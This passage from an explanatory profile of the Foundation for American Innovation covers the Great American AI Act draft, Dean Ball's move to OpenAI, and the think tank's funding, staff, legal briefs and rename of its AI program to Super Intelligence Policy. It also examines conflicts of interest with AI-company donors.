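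The bill is the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released as a discussion draft on June 4. Like Ball's proposal, it combines disclosure rules for large developers with three years of preemption. Many of the details differ:

| | Ball's proposal, October 2025 | Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State laws it would block | Laws aimed at developers on pricing, discrimination, disclosure and mental health | Laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models |
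| Who must disclose safety practices | Developers that spend the most on AI research | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and a model above a computing threshold, with more duties for the largest |
| Outside checks | None in Ball's summary | Licensed auditors, every six months |

The draft's computing threshold is 10²⁶ operations. Hammond had suggested that figure to OSTP in 2023, but the match proves little because the state laws use it too. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows in detail that the draft's safety rules closely track laws and bills in California, New York and Illinois. Ball had also borrowed from California, so his text and the draft would look alike even if nobody in Obernolte's office had read his.

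The sponsors' announcement, the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), does not mention Ball or FAI. It quotes a supporter, Representative Scott Franklin, who traces the bill to the House's bipartisan AI task force. The Institute for Law & AI describes months of negotiation in which Obernolte struggled to find a Democrat who would accept preemption, and reports that Mythos's hacking abilities persuaded Trahan to support a bill. Legislative staff may still have used Ball's draft, since he had published a complete statute that anyone could copy from, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

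The auditors may be a more promising link. The idea of licensed private bodies that check AI companies comes from Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball has been a policy fellow and senior advisor. A Fathom staff member claimed credit for that part of the bill in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. But the Illinois bill also requires outside audits, and IAPP's *A view from DC* presents the federal version as an expansion of the Illinois requirement. Ball called for certified auditors in his June essay, when the Obernolte-Trahan draft was already public, and pointed to the draft as the closest thing to what he had in mind.

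### The move to OpenAI

On June 18, 2026, Ball announced that he would join OpenAI on July 6 as head of Strategic Futures, a new team reporting to the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. In *That Untravell'd World*, Ball listed the team's subjects as catastrophic risk, AI that improves itself, the labor market, and relations between AI companies, governments and society. The team would work on legislative proposals and on how OpenAI governs itself. Ball remains a non-resident senior fellow at FAI.

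He explained that some of the most important decisions about AI would be made inside the companies, and that from outside he could discuss them only in the abstract. On the podcast he gave the example of internal deployment. A company may use a powerful model for its own research long before releasing it, and rules that apply at release don't cover that use. He had been thinking for a few months about joining a lab when OpenAI approached him.

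The Next Web's *Ahead of its IPO, OpenAI hires Trump's AI-policy architect* (2026) states the usual objection to such moves, that they make it harder to distinguish writing the rules from benefiting from them. OpenAI was preparing to go public and had just come under investigation by 42 state attorneys general, so an adviser who knew Washington was very valuable to it. The Revolving Door Project adds that OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, and that one of its main aims was to preempt state AI laws, a policy Ball had repeatedly supported.

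Ball's reply was mostly about his independence. He wrote that nobody at OpenAI would approve or edit his newsletter, his posts on X or his forthcoming book, and that he would not have taken the job otherwise. He listed exceptions, including lawsuits, unreleased products and confidential plans. He also said that his team was separate from Global Affairs, the company's lobbying group, though it works with that group's policy staff. "We won't always agree on everything, which is a good thing," Kwon said in a statement to Axios for *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*.

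Ball has a decent defense against the cruder version of the charge. He had been warning about state AI laws since he started his newsletter and published his preemption bill more than eight months before announcing the move, so he did not adopt the position for OpenAI's sake. He also criticized the administration he had served, which people who want to trade on their access tend to avoid.

Officials and researchers may write differently when an AI company might be their next employer, and a promise of editorial freedom after the move does not address that. Ball's timing is a little awkward, because he was probably already thinking about joining a lab when his May article advised the government on how to test the labs' models. In the same quarter he, Graves and their colleague Josh Wentzel organized an open letter, signed by the heads of major AI companies, in favor of mandatory screening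 of orders for synthetic DNA. The model specification rule in his 2025 bill would have required little of OpenAI, which he described at the time as the only company that already published one. None of this shows that he changed his views to suit a future employer. He mentioned OpenAI's advantage himself, and the case for DNA screening is strong regardless of who signs the letter. But readers of the May article could not have known whether he was considering such a job.

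FAI saw no problem with Dean Ball's move to OpenAI. In *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures*, Graves and Bodach (2026) called it "closer to an expansion of our relationship than an exit" and did not discuss conflicts of interest. Max Bodach is FAI's executive vice president. Critics would question that relationship, since FAI publishes on AI law, has long taken some of its money from corporations, and now shares a fellow with one of the companies the law would cover.

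Ball launched his team's blog on August 20. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, he asked how a free society can protect individual rights once governments no longer depend on human soldiers, officials and taxpayers. He argued that rulers have always needed the cooperation of many people, and that automation could remove that need even if elections continue. He proposed a balance of power in which no company or small group of companies dominates. Hammond's "AI and Leviathan" covers a similar subject. The post carries a notice that the views are the author's own, but the notice is too general to show how independent he is. How he handles a disagreement with OpenAI about a particular bill will be a better test.

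### Training people who already work in policy

FAI also reaches officials who never join its staff through its Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, an eight-week, part-time course in Washington for conservatives who work on policy. The second and third rounds each had 20 fellows, from government, think tanks, industry and universities. Speakers cover the computing power behind AI, its demand for electricity, national security and AI's effects on society and the family. The third round was under way in mid-2026.

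The AI Policy Leadership Network began around March 2026 and is larger, with almost 40 members from the executive branch, Congress, think tanks and industry. FAI runs it with the Center for a New American Security, a defense think tank, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which helps people with technical expertise into government. Members meet senior AI policy figures at off-the-record dinners, and in the spring they traveled to San Francisco to meet people at the leading AI companies. Unlike the fellowship, it is not described as a program for conservatives.

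In FAI's *Quarterly Update, Q4 2025* (2025), Graves wrote that dozens of people had gone through its talent programs that year. The programs have probably put FAI in touch with more working officials than all the job moves combined. Their effect is harder to trace, because most participants already had policy jobs and outsiders can't see how the dinners influenced them.

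## Growth and new leadership, 2025 to 2026

FAI took in about $20 million in 2025, four times as much as in 2024. Its revenue had grown slowly before that, from $4.4 million in 2021 to $5 million in 2024. The 2025 figure, from the foundation's *FAI's 2025 Growth and Program Breakdown* (2026), is preliminary and unaudited. It may also overstate what FAI can spend in a normal year, because nonprofits often record a grant covering several years as revenue in the first year.

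Graves wrote in FAI's letter on the fourth quarter of 2025 that headcount had nearly tripled. By January 2026 FAI had more than 30 full-time employees and 27 non-resident fellows. "The scrappy outsider phase is over," he told supporters. A few months later the staff moved into a new headquarters on Capitol Hill.

More than 150 donors contributed in 2025. The median gift was $25,000 and the average was $145,000. The half who gave $25,000 or less contributed at most about $2 million in total, so the other half must have given about nine-tenths of the money. FAI names many of its supporters but doesn't say how much each one gave.

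FAI attributes its growth to the stakes of its work. Politics probably helped too. Republicans had just returned to the White House, a former FAI board member was running the president's science office, and a right-of-center group that already had AI staff had become useful. FAI lists AI first among its four largest programs by funding.

Inc. ran a profile of FAI titled "Meet the Rave-Throwing Think Tank Shaping the Tech Right". The tech right is a loose name for technologists, investors and writers on the right who want faster technological progress. FAI says that Politico described it as a major force in federal AI policy and that The Information ranked it among the most important think tanks in technology. FAI's letter on the third quarter of 2025 calls the Politico piece a "mini-profile". This coverage is decent evidence of FAI's reputation in Washington, but not that FAI changed any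 particular policy.

### The people in charge

Graves was still executive director in August 2025, but he signed the third-quarter letter as president and CEO. He also sits on FAI's board. According to his FAI biography, he is treasurer of the board of the Institute for Progress, another technology think tank, and a member of the Polaris Council, which advises the GAO on science and technology. Both posts overlap with FAI's work, because FAI and the Institute for Progress released a book of industrial policy proposals together in 2025, and Graves's colleagues regularly publish plans for reforming the GAO.

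The second-ranking executive appears to be Max Bodach, who was executive vice president by mid-2025. His page on FAI's website, *Max Bodach*, lists earlier jobs as FAI's chief of staff and in public relations. Graves started out in new media, so FAI's top two executives both have communications backgrounds. Its AI specialists are a level below them.

Laurent Crenshaw was chairman as of January 2026 and had hosted FAI's gala in November 2025. Johnson, the co-founder, had become chairman in 2021. Mike Solana, who founded the technology publication Pirate Wires, was a board member in early 2026. Kmele Foster and Tamara Winter joined the board with Kratsios in May 2023, but it is unclear whether they still serve.

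In March 2026 FAI's leaders added a second organization, FAI Action, which works on energy and AI. US tax law allows a charity like FAI to do only limited lobbying. FAI Action is a 501(c)(4), a nonprofit that can lobby much more freely but whose donors can't deduct their gifts. Representative Josh Harder, a Democrat, spoke at its launch party. FAI had said its research contributed to his bill on energy permits, so its researchers and lobbyists may end up working with the same legislators on the same bills.

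### The AI program changes hands

Hammond started FAI's AI work in 2023. FAI's letter at the end of 2025 lists Sophia Brown-Heidenreich as director of that work, while Hammond was chief economist. After she left for CAISI, he took over the program and remained chief economist. The exact dates of the two changes are unclear.

Brown-Heidenreich was interested in how policymakers can learn what is happening in AI. She asked the Census Bureau to cover AI investment in its annual survey of businesses, and in a book review for American Affairs she argued that understanding the leading companies requires being in the room with their engineers. Hammond returned to lead the program, which his worries about institutions had shaped from the start.

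Ball had left for OpenAI that summer, and by then most of the people working under Hammond were research fellows, who rank below senior fellows. Drayson's *Updates from the AI Team* summarized their projects in July 2026 and mentioned that FAI was looking for a senior fellow on cybersecurity and AI.

Daniel King, who joined in the third quarter of 2025, works on the infrastructure behind AI. Late that year he wrote a guide for state governments on "behind-the-meter" power, meaning generators that supply a site such as a data center directly instead of through the public grid. Using them can be much faster than waiting for a grid connection, but other customers may end up paying for shared equipment. King looked for reforms that would speed up construction without shifting costs onto those customers.

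Blaine Dillingham, who arrived in early 2026, leads the work on surveillance and the concentration of power. In "Time to Make a Deal", Dillingham argued for a negotiated end to the long deadlock over surveillance law. "AI and Leviathan" raises a related concern, that a state with powerful AI could watch everyone. Vinny Pimpale, a fellow who joined after Dillingham, has written about how a gap in AI capabilities could endanger nuclear deterrence.

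Josh Wentzel, who works on biosecurity, joined as a senior fellow in the same quarter as Dillingham. Before he organized the open letter on DNA orders with Graves and Ball, he worked on proposals for federal screening rules. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill on the subject early in 2026. In its letter on the first quarter of 2026, FAI is more careful about Wentzel's role than it is in some of its statements about Ball. It says only that he worked on such proposals and doesn't claim that he wrote the bill.

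Joshua Levine runs FAI's Technology and Statecraft program. In a 2026 paper, "The Data Crunch", he and Tim Hwang, FAI's general counsel, proposed a "U.S. Data Accelerator" to open up government data and prepare it for AI developers. The government holds large amounts of data they could use, but much of it is hard to access or in unsuitable formats. In its letter on the second quarter of 2026, FAI described a House committee's instructions to NASA as consistent with this idea. However, the committee wanted NASA to buy more space data from companies, while the accelerator would supply government data to AI developers.

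### Frontier Legal Defense

Hwang also leads FAI's newest AI venture, a legal program called Frontier Legal Defense. He was Google's first global policy lead for AI and machine learning and later general counsel at three technology companies, including the AI developer Inflection AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *FAI Launches Frontier Legal Defense Program* (2026), published on June 29, argues that courts will settle many of the important questions about AI because Congress is deadlocked and presidents are acting by executive order. The program is meant to respond quickly to new cases and to train lawyers who understand the technology.

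Hwang had been doing this kind of work for at least a year, mostly through amicus briefs, legal arguments from someone who is not a party to the case. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over the use of their books to train AI. Hwang asked an appeals court to pause the certification of a class, the step that lets a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of a large group. He was concerned that certification could be a "death knell" for the company before any ruling on the merits. When potential damages are that large, a defendant may have to settle a case it could have won.

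Hwang's brief in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* was about intermediate copying, in which a developer copies text while training a model but the finished product doesn't reproduce it. He argued that courts should look at whether this copying has a different purpose from the original and takes no more than is reasonably necessary. That test would help AI developers of any size. It would also leave some copyright owners unpaid for work that made the product possible, which is the main objection to it.

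The Foundation for American Innovation's *Frontier Legal Defense* page lists three opponents: concentrated power, established companies that use the law to protect their profits, and government overreach. Opposing all three can create conflicts. A brief that protects Anthropic from government overreach also protects one of the most powerful AI companies. In copyright cases, the established company may be on either side, since Thomson Reuters is a large publisher and Ross was a startup. The program published a brief on October 30, 2026, in the copyright litigation against OpenAI, so large AI companies remain a big part of its caseload.

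### From AI Policy to Super Intelligence Policy

On November 2, 2026, FAI renamed its AI program Super Intelligence Policy. Hammond gave two main reasons in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*. The first was the speed of progress, since chatbots struggled with arithmetic when the program began in 2023 and the best models now make major mathematical discoveries in an afternoon. The second was that "artificial intelligence" covers too much, from spam filters to systems that can work in teams for weeks. He reserves "Super Intelligence", or SI, for "highly persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts along multiple dimensions" and that may soon surpass people at every mental task.

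Hammond borrowed an argument from the physicist Philip Anderson, who wrote in 1972 that large and complex systems have properties you cannot work out from their parts, so that psychology, for instance, isn't just applied biology. Hammond thinks the same is true of policy. In his view, today's AI systems are still neural networks trained on a lot of data, but at their present scale they raise problems that the old debates about social media algorithms did not prepare anyone for.

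This is a reasonable argument for separating the two subjects. US law defines AI as, roughly, any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. A rule for that whole category would cover both a spam filter and a system that can find security flaws in critical software. Hammond has also been consistent about this, since his 2023 proposal to register large training runs already singled out the most powerful models.

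Hammond's claim that today's leading models are "already Super Intelligent by any commonsense definition" is a weaker argument for the new name. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that "superintelligence" usually refers to a hypothetical intelligence beyond human abilities, and quotes a technology executive who defines it as surpassing the best human minds in virtually every field. The models meet Hammond's own definition, which only requires them to beat experts in several ways. But he conceded that they hadn't yet met the stricter definition when he wrote that they "may soon" surpass people at everything.

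On September 29, five weeks before FAI's change, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Trump has called people who keep the old term "the enemy". A think tank that wants to be heard in this administration has an obvious reason to adopt its vocabulary. Hammond didn't give that reason, though he joked about the Gulf of America, another of Trump's renamings.

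However, he did not adopt the definition in the president's order, which applies the new term to everything the law calls AI, including spam filters. Hammond wrote that FAI would generally avoid mixing up ordinary algorithms with the most advanced systems, and recommended that this and future administrations do the same. The advice may also have had a practical purpose. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reported that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, and Hammond's post appeared within that period. Kratsios, the former FAI board member, became the science adviser in 2025.

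Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat and critic of the order, said Congress would not use the new term except for a model that has reached superintelligence or is close to it. Hammond also wants a narrow meaning, and the two may differ mainly on which models qualify. Governor Gavin Newsom of California went further and ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

FAI has not kept strictly to the distinction either. One of Hammond's examples of SI policy is how to define humanoid robots in law without accidentally regulating robot vacuum cleaners, but lawyers would face that drafting problem even if nobody had built a superintelligent agent. FAI also released a browser extension, presumably partly as a joke, that changes every "AI" on the internet to "SI", which is the confusion Hammond warned about.

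### Money from AI companies

In 2025, 56 percent of FAI's funding came from foundations and nonprofits, 31 percent from industry and venture capital, and 13 percent from individuals. These proportions have changed little since 2020, though the amounts are very different. The industry and venture capital share of $20 million is about $6.2 million, more than FAI's entire revenue in 2024.

FAI lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the venture capital firm a16z among its past and present corporate supporters and event sponsors. Several leading AI labs sponsored the 2025 gala. FAI's list of supporters and sponsors also includes energy companies and firms such as Uber and Yelp, so the AI companies' share of the money could be well below 31 percent. FAI strictly prohibits gifts from foreign governments and from companies tied to countries such as China and Russia, but the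 rule does not cover American companies whose products its staff write about.

FAI's relationship with Anthropic is the most awkward case, because the company has been its supporter, its partner on a project and the beneficiary of its legal work. After the Department of War declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Hwang and research fellow Sam Roland filed a brief supporting the company's request for an emergency stay, which would suspend the decision while the case continued. Graves and Bodach published a statement arguing that blacklisting Anthropic would weaken American leadership in AI. Within a few months, FAI was also one of three organizations helping Anthropic review how its models handle political conversations.

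The brief is fairly easy to defend. Hwang and Roland argued that the government must follow the process Congress set before it can bar any American company from contracts on national security grounds. A think tank that distrusts government overreach would probably make the same argument for a company that had never funded it. Siding with Anthropic also meant opposing an administration that FAI's staff work with closely, which could have lost FAI some goodwill.

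FAI's people have criticized other supporters too. In late 2025 Luke Hogg published a study of how American technology companies had helped China's authoritarian government, with a scorecard for each company. The study covered Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Qualcomm, all of which (or, in Google's case, its parent company) appear on FAI's list of supporters. That is good evidence that donors don't have a veto. But being tough on China is popular on the American right, and a report on past business there hurts a company less than a new federal rule would. Copyright is a harder test of donors' influence, because AI companies have a great deal of money at stake. Hwang's briefs in *Bartz* and *Ross* favored the developers, although Graves had taken a similar position in 2023, when FAI was much smaller.

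FAI's main institutional answer is its open voice policy, which lets staff disagree with one another in public. Hammond and Dillingham used this freedom to call a bill named the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act "a disaster", and Hammond has also attacked the president's decisions on selling chips to China. FAI's donors disagree too, so no single position would please both Coefficient Giving and a16z. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds work on the dangers of advanced AI, while a16z has campaigned against much of the regulation that such work recommends.

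The policy protects what people say once FAI has hired them. It has much less effect on whom FAI hires and which projects it can afford, where $6 million a year from industry is most likely to matter. The policy also lets FAI treat an unpopular position as the fellow's own view, while its letters to supporters list it under "Impact" when Congress or the White House does something a fellow recommended. FAI Action will find this harder, since a lobbying group has to decide which bills it supports.
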